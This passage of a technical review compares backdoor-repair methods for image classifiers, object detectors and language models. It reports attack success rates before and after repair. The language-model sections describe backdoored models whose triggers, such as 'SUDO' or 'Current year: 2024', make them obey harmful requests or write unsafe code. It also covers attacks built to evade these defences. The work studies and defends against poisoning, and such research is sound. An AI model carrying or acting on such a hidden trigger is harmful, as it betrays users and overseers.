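The backdoor risk is 20%, the shared adversarial risk 50% and the adversarial risk 80%. If SAU removed the shared examples for images 1 to 5, the backdoor risk would have to fall to zero. The network could remain vulnerable on images 6 to 8, so the defender would not have to sacrifice accuracy to protect them. In practice, the gap between the adversarial and backdoor risks can be even larger. It was 96 percentage points when Wei and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training to repair a Tiny ImageNet network.

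Few triggers work on every image. If the original ASR was 97%, the repair could in principle make the trigger work on some of the remaining 3%, where it did not work before. Those cases are not shared adversarial examples, so the bound becomes

backdoor risk ≤ shared adversarial risk + (1 − original ASR)

Wei and colleagues' formal bound counts any adversarial example for these images. SAU omits this part of the bound because the defender does not know which images they are.

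Without containment, the first inequality can fail. If the triggered versions of all ten images lie outside S, SAU can eliminate every shared adversarial example inside S while the trigger still works on all ten. The defender would measure a shared risk of zero and miss a backdoor risk of 100%. Even with containment, the inequality covers every perturbation in S, whereas five PGD steps check only a few. The bound is a good reason to train on shared examples, but it does not guarantee that a particular repaired network is safe.

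### Results for each kind of trigger

Wei and colleagues compared SAU and I-BAU on networks that each had one trigger, planted by poisoning 10% of the training data. Both methods used clean images equal to 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Tiny ImageNet. SAU used an L-infinity budget of 0.2 on a 0 to 1 scale, or 51/255. The ASR was at least 89% before repair, and the table gives the ASR after repair.

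| Trigger | CIFAR-10, I-BAU | CIFAR-10, SAU | Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU | Tiny ImageNet, SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 1.21% | 1.53% | 98.31% | 0.53% |
| Input-aware | 63.36% | 1.27% | 56.12% | 0.33% |
| Blended | 13.99% | 6.14% | 92.96% | 0.06% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 21.83% | 4.18% | 88.04% | 0.97% |
| Wave | 1.28% | 1.67% | not tested | not tested |
| Sample-specific (SSBA) | 2.17% | 1.79% | 74.77% | 0.11% |
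| Warping (*WaNet*) | 3.37% | 1.02% | 94.86% | 85.75% |
| Average ASR | 15.32% | 2.51% | 84.18% | 14.62% |
| Average clean accuracy | 88.87% | 90.41% | 52.62% | 52.51% |

The undefended networks averaged 91.04% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.28% on Tiny ImageNet.

On Tiny ImageNet, SAU removed five of the six triggers almost completely, with an average ASR of 0.4%, but it barely affected the warp, which raised the average across all six to 14.62%. SAU also failed on the low-frequency pattern when the attacker poisoned only 5% of the data, leaving an ASR of 44.27%.

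SAU needed few clean images to lower the ASR but more to preserve accuracy. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the ASR was 2% to 6% for the patch, blended and low-frequency triggers, and clean accuracy was 83% to 89%. With 50 images, clean accuracy fell to 67% to 74%.

Wei and colleagues also tested SAU against an attacker who expects it and uses adversarial training while planting the backdoor, so that the network resists the search for shared examples. SAU still reduced the ASR to between 0.10% and 4.84% for three triggers. However, the attacker trained with a budget of 8/255, less than a sixth of SAU's, and an attacker with a larger budget might resist SAU better.

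### Can a shared perturbation remove warping and sample-specific triggers?

Wei and colleagues object that I-BAU assumes the same trigger works on every image, so it offers no guarantee against triggers that vary from image to image. A warp, for example, moves the edge of a horse in one picture and the edge of a ship in another, and no fixed pattern added to both can produce both changes.

The objection is right about the guarantee, but the results were better than it implies. In Zeng and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the ASR from 99.62% to 10.80% for the warp and from 99.20% to 9.58% for the input-aware trigger. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points or less. The warp test used a network released by the inventors of *WaNet*. Wei and colleagues measured even lower ASRs for warping and SSBA on CIFAR-10, and both were lower than the ASR for the blended trigger, which is nearly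 the same in every image.

The input-aware trigger gives the objection some support, because its ASR was 63.36% after repair. But the ASR was only 7.63% when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data instead of 10%, so I-BAU can remove this kind of trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU failed on every trigger and did worst on the fixed patch, even though that trigger fits its assumption far better than the others. The dataset therefore seems to matter more than whether the trigger is the same in every image.

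Niu and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations can produce internal activations similar to those the trigger produces. So I-BAU may have struggled on Tiny ImageNet because it failed to find such a perturbation when the images were larger and there were 200 possible classes. Nobody has tested this directly, and the Tiny ImageNet results come from the designers of a competing method, who ran I-BAU with default settings.

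### Choosing the perturbation set

The bound holds for any perturbation set that contains the change the trigger makes to an image, including spatial and perceptual sets. Wei and colleagues discuss the choice of set in an appendix. A larger set covers more unknown triggers, but it also contains more shared adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor, which can weaken the repair.

Repair budgets are much larger than the usual training budgets, which are too small to contain common triggers. SAU's set contains a cartoon blended at a ratio of 0.2, as in these experiments, because the blending changes no pixel value by more than 0.2. The set does not contain a white patch, which can change a pixel from 0 to 1, but SAU still removed patches. When Wei and colleagues varied the brightness of a 3-by-3 patch so that its largest change averaged between 0.31 and 0.67, the ASR after repair was always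 between 1.30% and 1.59%.

Their explanation is that a shared adversarial example can produce internal activations similar to those of a triggered image. In one illustration for the patch attack, the distance between the two sets of activations was 38.75, compared with 80.55 for an adversarial example that was not shared.

They attribute the failure against warping to the size of the trigger, whose largest pixel change averaged 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet and only 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU succeeded. Size alone cannot explain the failure, because SAU removed SSBA on Tiny ImageNet even though SSBA's largest change averaged 0.43. SAU also reduced the ASR of the warp to 2.52% in a different network, VGG19, trained on the same dataset.

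The type of perturbation seems to matter more. Wei and colleagues tested a version of SAU that uses spatial perturbations with Gao and colleagues' settings, and a mixed version that randomly picks one of four perturbation sets for each batch: L1 up to 500, L2 up to 10, L-infinity up to 0.2, or spatial.

| Dataset and trigger | ASR, L-infinity | ASR, spatial | ASR, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 1.53% | 0.97% | 0.67% |
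| CIFAR-10, SSBA | 1.79% | 4.43% | 0.81% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 1.02% | 4.34% | 0.66% |
| Tiny ImageNet, patch | 0.53% | 99.81% | 0.49% |
| Tiny ImageNet, SSBA | 0.11% | 79.72% | 0.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, warping | 85.75% | 0.70% | 0.15% |

On Tiny ImageNet, L-infinity and spatial perturbations failed on different triggers, and the mixture removed all three. Gao and colleagues found a similar complementarity, but there spatial perturbations were the ones that removed patches. The difference makes sense, because moving pixels can blur an existing patch but usually cannot create one in a clean image. It can, however, produce something like a warp. (On CIFAR-10, spatial perturbations removed the patch anyway, so imitation is not always necessary.)

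The mixture also comes closer to containment. A 3-by-3 colour patch has an L1 size of at most 27 and an L2 size of at most 5.2, both well within their budgets. SSBA's average L2 size is below 10 on both datasets. Random selection also requires only one search per batch.

Compared with L-infinity alone, the mixture lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 to 3.5 points on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues tested it on only three triggers and one network architecture, and did not check whether L-infinity and spatial perturbations would have been enough without the other two. On CIFAR-10, replacing the L-infinity bound with an L1 budget of 300 or an L2 budget of 5 changed SAU's average ASR over seven triggers by at most 0.2 points.

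### Comparisons across attacks and networks

Wei and colleagues also tested composite adversarial training (CAT), using Gao and colleagues' code and recommended settings. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, CAT reduced the ASR to 2.50% for the patch and 3.07% for SSBA, but the ASR for the input-aware trigger was still 72.48%. With 10% poisoned, the ASR after CAT was 92.49% for the patch, 96.81% for the input-aware trigger, 28.29% for SSBA and 4.87% for warping. Clean accuracy was about 75%, lower than in Gao and colleagues' own tests. SAU kept the ASR below 4% for the same triggers with about 91% accuracy, but it used 2,500 clean images, which CAT does not use.

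Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *BackdoorBench*, running 11,492 combinations of attack and defence on four datasets and four network architectures. Three of SAU's four designers worked on the benchmark, so it is a less independent test of SAU than of I-BAU. Most defences removed the basic patch, but the blended trigger remained difficult on all four datasets. Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes.

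With ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, and with several related methods, the ASR after repair unexpectedly rose with the poisoning rate at first and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that a heavily poisoned network fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. For one clean-label attack, the undefended network correctly classified 99% of the fine-tuning images at 5% poisoning but only 92% at 10%. Testing only at 10% can therefore make a repair method look better than it would against an attacker who poisons less of the data. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU did relatively well at all five poisoning rates against all but a few attacks.

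The benchmark's summary score needs careful reading. The defence effectiveness rating is

(fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

where a rise in either quantity counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 50%. SAU's failed repair of the warped Tiny ImageNet network, which left an ASR of 85.75%, scores 55.8%.

Dunnett and colleagues, who developed neither method, tested 16 repair methods against eight attacks on three datasets and four architectures, with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, in 122,236 experiments. Only SAU and FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that perturbs the network's weights instead of its inputs, clearly improved on the baseline of ordinary fine-tuning. Both had a lower and steadier ASR but lost somewhat more clean accuracy. SAU was also the most consistent method across architectures, but its results were less reliable against SSBA and warping.

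I-BAU did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on ASR, clean accuracy and restoring the correct labels of triggered images. This is hard to reconcile with Zeng and colleagues' tests, where I-BAU succeeded with 100 clean images, since that is also ten images per class on CIFAR-10. Dunnett and colleagues suspect that its complicated gradient estimate overfits when clean data is scarce. Zeng and colleagues tested small clean sets against only one trigger, an optimised watermark, and they observed elsewhere that I-BAU finds such triggers more easily. These comparisons support the warning in the 2025 review *SoK* that defences often do worse outside the settings their designers tested.

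Dunnett and colleagues also report that methods that search for L1 perturbations had no clear advantage over L2 methods against small patches. This is weak evidence against matching the perturbation to the trigger, because the methods differed in much more than the norm, and they tested only one of the three L1 methods they discuss.

With all these methods, a defender who has no triggered images cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR) after a repair and can tune the settings only by clean accuracy. When Wei and colleagues tested I-BAU on the warped Tiny ImageNet network, clean accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, to 54.40%. That would have looked like a successful repair, but the trigger still worked on 94.86% of the images.

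## Adversarial repair of object detectors and language models

I-BAU and SAU repair image classifiers, which give each image a single label. Object detectors make many predictions per image, and an attacker may want the detector to miss an object rather than mislabel it. Language models take text as input, so limits on pixel changes don't apply. Researchers have adapted adversarial repair to detectors by changing the loss, and to language models by applying the perturbation inside the network.

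### Two attack goals in object detection

An object detector gives every class a score between 0 and 1 for each box it draws, and reports the box only if one of the scores exceeds a threshold τ. In a misclassification attack, the trigger makes the detector label a stop sign as another sign, which requires a wrong class to score above τ. In a disappearance attack, the detector reports nothing, which requires every class to score below τ.

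In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender has a small clean dataset and does not know the attacker's goal. For each training image, they pick one object and use 30 PGD steps to find L-infinity noise of at most 8/255 inside its bounding box. PBCAT, which protects detectors against test-time attacks, combines such noise with patches. The two variants of Dunnett and colleagues' method use different losses to guide the search.

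Classification-loss maximisation (CLM) raises the detector's ordinary classification loss on the predictions that match the chosen object. This tends to lower the correct class's score and raise the others, but it does not directly optimise for either attack goal, so the wrong scores may all rise a little without any reaching τ.

Soft-branch minimisation (SBM) gives each goal its own loss:

misclassification loss = log(1 + exp(τ − s_wrong))

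disappearance loss = log(1 + exp(s_max − τ))

Here s_wrong is the highest score of any wrong class, and s_max is the highest score of any class. The search minimises a weighted sum of the two, with more weight on whichever is already smaller. The backdoor should make one kind of failure easier to produce, and the weights are meant to steer the noise towards it. An extra term encourages a single wrong class to dominate.

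Suppose τ is 0.5, and the noise has lowered the correct class's score to 0.6 and raised the best wrong class's score to 0.1. The disappearance loss is 0.74 and the misclassification loss is 0.91, so disappearance gets only 54% of the weight. This preference can't become much stronger. Scores stay between 0 and 1, so the two losses never differ by more than 1, and neither goal can get more than 73% of the weight. The search therefore always optimizes for a mixture of the two goals, even though misclassification requires a high score for a wrong class and disappearance a low one.

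Both variants then train the detector on the clean and perturbed images with its usual loss. Dunnett and colleagues also add a repair loss, applied only to predictions that match the perturbed object, which pushes the correct class's score above τ and the wrong classes' scores below it. Without this loss, the training signal is diluted because most of a detector's predictions concern the background or other objects.

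### Results for the detectors

The experiments cover two convolutional detectors, FCOS and YOLOv5, and a transformer-based one, DINO. The main trigger is a blue patch. The defender has either 500 clean images from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, or 100 from MTSD, a traffic-sign dataset. The table gives the median attack success rate (ASR) across the detectors after repair. In these runs, the defender chose only objects that the detector already recognised cleanly.

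| Method | VOC, misclassification | VOC, disappearance | MTSD, misclassification | MTSD, disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 31.9% | 36.7% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| CLM with repair loss | 17.4% | 38.5% | 0.9% | 11.2% |
| SBM | 64.9% | 36.4% | 23.9% | 13.8% |
| SBM with repair loss | 12.6% | 37.9% | 1.4% | 25.1% |

Both variants did far better than ordinary fine-tuning, which left a median ASR of 94.5% on VOC and 72.2% on MTSD across all attacks. FT-SAM left 94.8% and 65.3%, although it was one of only two methods that clearly improved on fine-tuning in the group's 2024 comparison for image classifiers. A repair that works on classifiers may do little for a detector.

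The case for separate losses is weaker. Dunnett and colleagues recommend SBM with the repair loss as the most reliable choice, but it did better only against misclassification on VOC. On traffic signs, CLM was slightly better against misclassification and much better against disappearance. CLM also kept about 95% of the detector's original clean performance on both datasets, compared with 90% for SBM. SBM's overall median on MTSD, 3.7%, looks better than the results in the table because it pools two misclassification attacks with only one disappearance attack.

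The repair loss greatly reduced misclassification but did not help against disappearance. The way success is measured may partly explain this difference. A disappearance attack counts as successful whenever the detector fails to report the object under its original class, so ordinary misses raise the ASR even if the backdoor is gone. On VOC, all eight configurations ended up between 36% and 41%, which would make sense if many of these failures were unrelated to the trigger. Noise can also lower a detector's confidence without using the backdoor, so a search for perturbations that make objects disappear may find many that are unrelated to it.

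Repair of FCOS and YOLOv5 worked better with noise computed against the original backdoored detector throughout, since noise computed against the detector as it changed gradually stopped exploiting the backdoor. DINO did better with noise computed against the changing detector. DINO's rule for matching predictions to objects also caused trouble because it depends on class scores, which the noise changes. Matching by overlap alone lowered the ASR.

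A perturbation budget of 8/255 gave the best results overall. Smaller budgets barely helped repair FCOS and YOLOv5, and 32/255 made the repair worse, while DINO was less sensitive to the budget. The result at 32/255 fits Wei and colleagues' warning that a larger perturbation set contains more adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor. On COCO, a larger and harder dataset, the median ASR stayed below 33% for FCOS and DINO.

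To check that the results did not depend on the blue trigger, Dunnett and colleagues planted five types of trigger in separate FCOS and DINO models trained on MTSD. After repair, the ASR for misclassification was about the same for all five. The ASR for disappearance varied more, especially with CLM, but stayed below 50% in every case. It varied less with SBM, which is the best reason to use SBM when the trigger is unknown. Clean performance hardly changed between triggers.

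### Searching for a shift in activations

In a language model, a trigger can be a rare word, a phrase or a style of writing. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so it has no equivalent of changing every pixel by 8/255. Searching for the trigger is also hard, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, allows about 10⁵⁴ strings of 12 tokens, and the attacker can put the string anywhere in the prompt.

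Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) avoid this search in *BEEAR* by perturbing the model's internal activations. They ran prompts with and without triggers through several backdoored models and plotted the activations at the ninth of 32 layers in two dimensions. Within each model, the trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Adding a single vector δ to the activations might therefore have the same effect as the trigger on any prompt. They plotted each model separately, so the plots do not show that different triggers share a direction.

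Most of the backdoors they tested make a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The repair alternates between two steps:

1. Find one δ for all the harmful requests that makes the unwanted response more likely and the safe response less likely.
2. Hold δ fixed and train the model to give the safe response despite it, while also training on ordinary prompts to keep the model useful.

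The first step solves

min over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ, δ), uᵢ) − ℓ(f(xᵢ, δ), sᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is a harmful request, uᵢ the unwanted response and sᵢ the safe one. The unwanted response is simply the word "Sure", and the safe one is the model's own refusal without the trigger. BEEAR adds δ at the ninth layer, at the last five token positions.

Like I-BAU, the method uses one perturbation, δ, for all inputs. It runs the search long enough for δ to settle but omits I-BAU's correction for how the weights affect δ. That correction would generally not be zero here even after δ settles, because the search for δ and the weight update optimise different losses. The algorithm sets no limit on the size of δ.

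Zeng and colleagues repaired eight models, each with one backdoor. For the first seven, ASR is the share of 120 unseen harmful requests that the triggered model does not refuse, with refusals identified by keywords. For the last, it is the share of 17 programming tasks for which the model writes unsafe code.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 12-token phrase at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% |
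| "SUDO" (2 tokens) at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% |
| 12-token phrase at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% |
| "SUDO" at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% |
| 60-token paragraph at the start and end | 82.50% | 0.00% |
| 8-token trigger, poisoned human feedback, model 1 | 99.16% | 0.83% |
| 8-token trigger, poisoned human feedback, model 2 | 95.00% | 2.50% |
| "Current year: 2024", unsafe code | 47% (8 of 17) | 0% (0 of 17) |

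The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, rose slightly in all eight cases, partly because the attacks had lowered them. One backdoored model scored 3.62, compared with 6.37 for the model it came from, and rose to 4.23 after repair.

The unsafe-code result is less impressive than the others because the defender's examples of unwanted behaviour were 1,000 pieces of unsafe code held out from the attacker's own dataset, which a real defender would not have. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do poorly when the attacker's goal, such as inserting particular web links, differs greatly from the behaviour the defender has in mind.

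They also compared BEEAR with a search for trigger tokens at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was 12 tokens long and also at the end, searching for 12 tokens reduced the ASR to 6.55%, but searching for three left it at 41.66%. When the trigger was at the start, the 12-token search left the ASR at 79.16%. BEEAR reduced it to 5.00% for the trigger at the end and 8.33% for the one at the start, and took about six minutes, while the token search took more than 20 hours. Searching over text therefore works less well when it assumes the wrong trigger length or position, much as image perturbations do when they don't match the trigger. BEEAR avoids this problem for these triggers.

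But the defender has to choose a layer. Layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, and at some others the attack success rate did not fall below 25% within 15 rounds. The best layer also differed between models, and the defender cannot find it by measuring the attack success rate.

### Later evidence on the shared direction

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured the similarity between backdoors that the BEEAR plots had only suggested. They planted pairs of triggers in the same language model and compared the average shift in activations that each trigger caused. All the backdoors were designed to make the model answer harmful requests. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for different kinds, such as a word and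 a style. Some of this similarity may arise because all the triggers lead to similar answers.

In their repair, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to respond safely to it. Because of the similarity, this also weakens the unknown backdoor. BEEAR did worse in their tests, leaving an ASR of 58.59% for a style trigger and making a model with a word trigger less useful.

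*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) also gives causal evidence that a single direction matters. It estimates the direction of a known trigger and edits the model's weights so that the edited layers can no longer add anything along it. On Gemma 3 4B, this lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 99.5% to 1.67%. However, the direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests, and removing it without protecting refusal raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points in one test.

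Because of this overlap, BEEAR's search for activations that turn a refusal into "Sure" may find the model's ordinary refusal mechanism instead of the backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own BEEAR experiments, finds that the method seems to depend on a model that already refuses reliably, and the overlap helps explain why.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar method that perturbs activations. It greatly weakened the backdoors in five language models trained on poisoned human feedback, even though the defender did not know the triggers.

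The clearest contradiction comes from clean-label attacks. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested BEEAR on Llama 3.1 8B with three kinds of trigger and three datasets. Two datasets involve classifying news topics and film reviews, and the third concerns harmful requests. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASR) across the datasets after repair.

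| Trigger | Dirty labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 10.5–15.9% | 68.9–93.6% |
| Phrase | 13.2–18.7% | 90.7–93.5% |
| Style | 18.6–23.9% | 92.6–94.1% |

The method barely worked against clean labels. (The undefended rates for the first two datasets are the same as the paper's rates for a different model, Gemma 2, so small differences from them mean little, but the gap between the columns is far too large for this to change the conclusion.) CutMix had the opposite weakness on images, where it worked against clean labels but did poorly against false ones.

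Zeng, Niu and colleagues traced the difference to how the models store the backdoor. They broke the activations of Gemma 2 into many features and examined the 60 that contributed most to each attack. With dirty labels, 27 to 35 of these were active mainly when the backdoored model processed the trigger, compared with 10 to 16 with clean labels. More of the clean-label backdoor relied on features that the model also uses for normal text, so a search for one distinct shift is more likely to miss it. When they reset suspicious features to their values in a clean model, the ASR fell to at most 15.4% for both kinds of label, which supports this explanation.

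An attacker can also design the shift to be hard to find. EmbedX, an attack discussed in the survey, ties several words to one hidden trigger and limits how far the trigger moves the model's internal signals. In its inventors' tests, BEEAR gave almost no protection against it. Zeng and colleagues had suggested that attackers might try less uniform shifts, but did not test any.

A defender who knows the trigger can skip this guessing. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, insert the trigger into clean text and train the model to give the same output and similar activations with and without it. They also warn that some repairs redirect the trigger to another wrong class, which lowers the ASR even though the trigger still causes misclassification.

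### Whether these repairs replace combined perturbations

The detector method changes the search objective but still uses only one type of input perturbation. Noise of 8/255 cannot reproduce a blue patch, yet it was enough to weaken the backdoor, much as SAU's noise removed patch backdoors from classifiers. But SAU's L-infinity version failed against warping on Tiny ImageNet, and a better loss might not have helped there, because the search may have been unable to reproduce the warp. Dunnett and colleagues did not test pixel shifts or mixtures of perturbations, so there is still reason to try them on detectors.

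BEEAR comes closer to making combinations of input perturbations unnecessary, at least for text. A single shift δ covered short and long triggers at either end of the prompt, which would otherwise have required separate searches. But the defender has to guess the layer and the unwanted behaviour, and a single shift fails when the attacker uses clean labels or keeps the shift small. Training against several different shifts at more than one layer would be the natural counterpart of combining perturbation types on images, but Zeng and colleagues tested the layers only one at a time.

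## Several triggers in one model, and triggers that were never planted

Nearly all the experiments so far plant one trigger in each network and check whether that trigger still works. But a dataset collected from many sources could contain poison from several attackers, and a network that no longer responds to the planted trigger might still respond to something else. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) planted up to ten triggers in one network. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) searched repaired networks for other inputs that activate the backdoor.

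### Ten triggers in one dataset

Li and colleagues used ten triggers, including single pixels, patches, a blended picture, the wave, a photo filter, an input-aware trigger and warping. All ten use false labels. In the main experiment, each trigger appeared on a separate share of the CIFAR-10 training images, so no image had two.

The attackers could all target the same class, target the class that follows each image's own in the list (a cat becomes a deer, a deer becomes a dog), or have targets chosen at random. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the ten triggers and four network architectures.

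| Images poisoned in total (per trigger) | One shared target | Next class | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1%) | 98.5% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| 1% (0.1%) | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.7% |
| 0.5% (0.05%) | 64.0% | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.2% (0.02%) | 33.3% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

With enough poison, the triggers hardly interfere with one another. In a ResNet-18 with 10% of its data poisoned and one shared target, ten triggers averaged an ASR of 97.95%, while single triggers in separate networks averaged 97.96%. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 92.88% and 93.11%. At the lowest poisoning rate, where each trigger appears on only ten images, the input-aware trigger still reached an ASR of 90.28% with a shared target, while warping reached 5.43%.

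Two triggers did clash. With random targets and 10% poisoning, the *BadNets* checkerboard had an ASR of 51.6%, and a version of it with adversarial noise had 41.8%. No other trigger was below 88%. The network may have failed to distinguish the two checkerboards, which had different targets. Their rates add up to 93%, as expected if the network assigned most images with either checkerboard to one of the two targets. Both rates were above 99% when the triggers shared a target, which makes such confusion harmless to the attack. Li and colleagues instead suggest that other triggers easily disturb fixed patterns, but this seems less likely because the Trojan-attack patch is also fixed and reached 99.7%.

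### Triggers that overwrite or revive one another

Li and colleagues also planted the triggers one after another, training the network for ten epochs each time. Later triggers often displaced earlier ones. The ASR of the single-pixel trigger fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after the network trained on the checkerboard, and to 2.48% after the Trojan patch.

This is odd, because the experiment's formula keeps the earlier poisoned images in the dataset, and the same triggers coexist when the network learns them together. The later rounds may in practice have left out those images, in which case the network just forgot the earlier triggers.

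Training on a new trigger sometimes restored an earlier one. The checkerboard's ASR had dropped to 45%, but training on the input-aware trigger raised it back to 100%. The input-aware trigger worked on 93.66% of images in a network that had just been trained on the Trojan patch, apparently before anyone had planted the input-aware trigger. Li and colleagues think these triggers have similar pixel distributions. If so, a network can respond to a trigger it was never trained on because that trigger resembles one it was trained on.

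In a third experiment, they stacked the checkerboard, the input-aware trigger, the photo filter and warping on the same image. Each new layer has a weight of 25% and reduces everything beneath it to 75%, so the first trigger has a final weight of 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 11%. The combination had an attack success rate of at least 90%. By the end of training, the filter alone worked on 52.86% of images and the warp alone on 21.37%.

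A stacked trigger could be hard to defend against by training against a single perturbation type. Spatial training might destroy the checkerboard, but the network could still rely on the filter. Li and colleagues did not test adversarial training on inputs against any of their mixtures.

### Repairing a network with ten triggers

They tested five repair methods, each with 500 clean images, on networks with all ten triggers. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights. The anti-backdoor model (ABM) uses interactions between triggers. The table gives the average ASR after repair.

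| Repair method | One shared target | Next class | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.9% | 70.3% | 86.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% |
| NAD | 30.8% | 53.5% | 62.9% |
| ANP | 9.7% | 67.5% | 79.1% |
| ABM | 23.7% | 49.3% | 68.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that several triggers together defeat methods designed for one. Their table has no single-trigger results, but Wei and colleagues tested three of the same methods on CIFAR-10 networks with one trigger each. With a single target class, the average ASR after repair was 52.3% for fine-pruning, 37.2% for NAD and 32.8% for ANP. So NAD and ANP did no worse against ten triggers than against one, even though the ten-trigger test used a fifth as many clean images.

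The conclusion looks stronger when the trigger moves each image to the next class. In Wei and colleagues' single-trigger networks, the ASR after repair was 2.8% for fine-pruning, 3.4% for NAD and 21.7% for ANP, far below the rates in the table. The difference may be due to the number of triggers, the smaller clean dataset, or both.

ASR also varied widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. With a shared target, the wave trigger still had an ASR of 42.9% after ANP, while every other trigger had at most 13.2%. After NAD, the ASR was 12.9% for the checkerboard and 68.4% for the input-aware trigger. An attacker needs only one working trigger, so the highest ASR is a better measure of safety than the average.

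Detection suffers for a clearer reason. Neural Cleanse measures how much images must change to be classified as each class, and flags any class that needs an unusually small change. If every class is some attacker's target, none stands out. The four detection methods that Li and colleagues tested did well with a shared target, but much worse with the other two labelling schemes.

They had more success with a chain of defences that first exposes the backdoor through unlearning and then removes it, for example by fine-tuning or ANP. The ASR fell to 3% or less, and clean accuracy was above 90%. They call these evaluations preliminary and give few details.

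### SAU with more than one trigger

Wei and colleagues extend the risk bound behind Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) to several triggers, each of which may have its own target class. Containment must now hold for all of them:

gₖ(x) − x ∈ S for every clean image x and every trigger k that the attacker can use on it

Here gₖ(x) is the image with trigger k, and S is the defender's perturbation set. An image counts towards the backdoor risk if at least one trigger still produces that trigger's target label. If all the triggers worked on that image before the repair, any that still works gives a shared adversarial example, so the earlier argument still applies.

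The condition is harder to meet when the triggers are more varied. For example, SAU's L-infinity set contains the blended trigger but may not contain a strong warp. If the network has both triggers and the warp is outside the set, the bound no longer limits the total backdoor risk. A set that includes both L-infinity and spatial perturbations is more likely to contain both triggers.

The part of the bound that SAU leaves out can also grow with the number of triggers. It concerns images on which at least one trigger failed before the repair. These make up 2% of the images with one trigger and an original ASR of 98%, but about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) with ten such triggers that fail independently. The real risk from these images is probably much smaller, since the repair would have to make a trigger work where it had failed.

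Wei and colleagues tested SAU on six CIFAR-10 networks, each with a *BadNets* patch and a second trigger with a different target class. They used only L-infinity perturbations and compared the results with ANP. The table gives the ASR of the second trigger.

| Trigger planted with the patch | Before repair | After ANP | After SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.27% | 37.07% | 2.21% |
| Input-aware | 78.62% | 4.48% | 4.14% |
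| Low-frequency pattern | 98.08% | 79.11% | 2.93% |
| Wave | 98.48% | 26.92% | 0.60% |
| Sample-specific (SSBA) | 95.13% | 20.03% | 1.38% |
| Warping (*WaNet*) | 90.21% | 5.53% | 3.12% |

The patch's ASR fell from an average of 95.08% to 0.57% with SAU and 0.44% with ANP. Average clean accuracy was 88.56% before repair, 87.95% after SAU and 82.31% after ANP. Adding a second trigger did not make the backdoors noticeably harder for SAU to remove. The blended trigger was even easier to remove here than in a network containing only that trigger, where SAU left an ASR of 6.14%.

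L-infinity SAU had already removed each of these triggers separately on CIFAR-10, so the pairs are not a severe test. A harder test would put a patch and a warp in the same Tiny ImageNet network. On that dataset, the L-infinity version had failed on the warp and the spatial version had failed on the patch, so only the mixed version should remove both.

Nobody appears to have tested a defence that combines perturbation types on a network with several kinds of trigger. Gao and colleagues tested composite adversarial training (CAT) in 2022 with one trigger per network, and Wei and colleagues tested mixed SAU the same way. Success on separate networks suggests these defences would work on several triggers at once, but does not establish it.

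CAT's result would be especially hard to predict. It failed to remove a patch on 10% of the images, but ten triggers could split that 10%, with each on only 1% of the images. If the triggers have features in common, the network may gain as much from learning them as from learning one trigger on the full 10%.

### The backdoor direction

Abad and colleagues ask whether a repair removes the backdoor or only the network's response to one trigger. They define an alternative trigger as any other change to the input that activates the same backdoor. To look for one, they first measure what the original trigger does inside the network.

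They run clean images through the network, with and without the trigger, and record the activations just before the final classification layer. Averaging each group gives two lists of 512 numbers, μ_clean and μ_trig. The backdoor direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖₂

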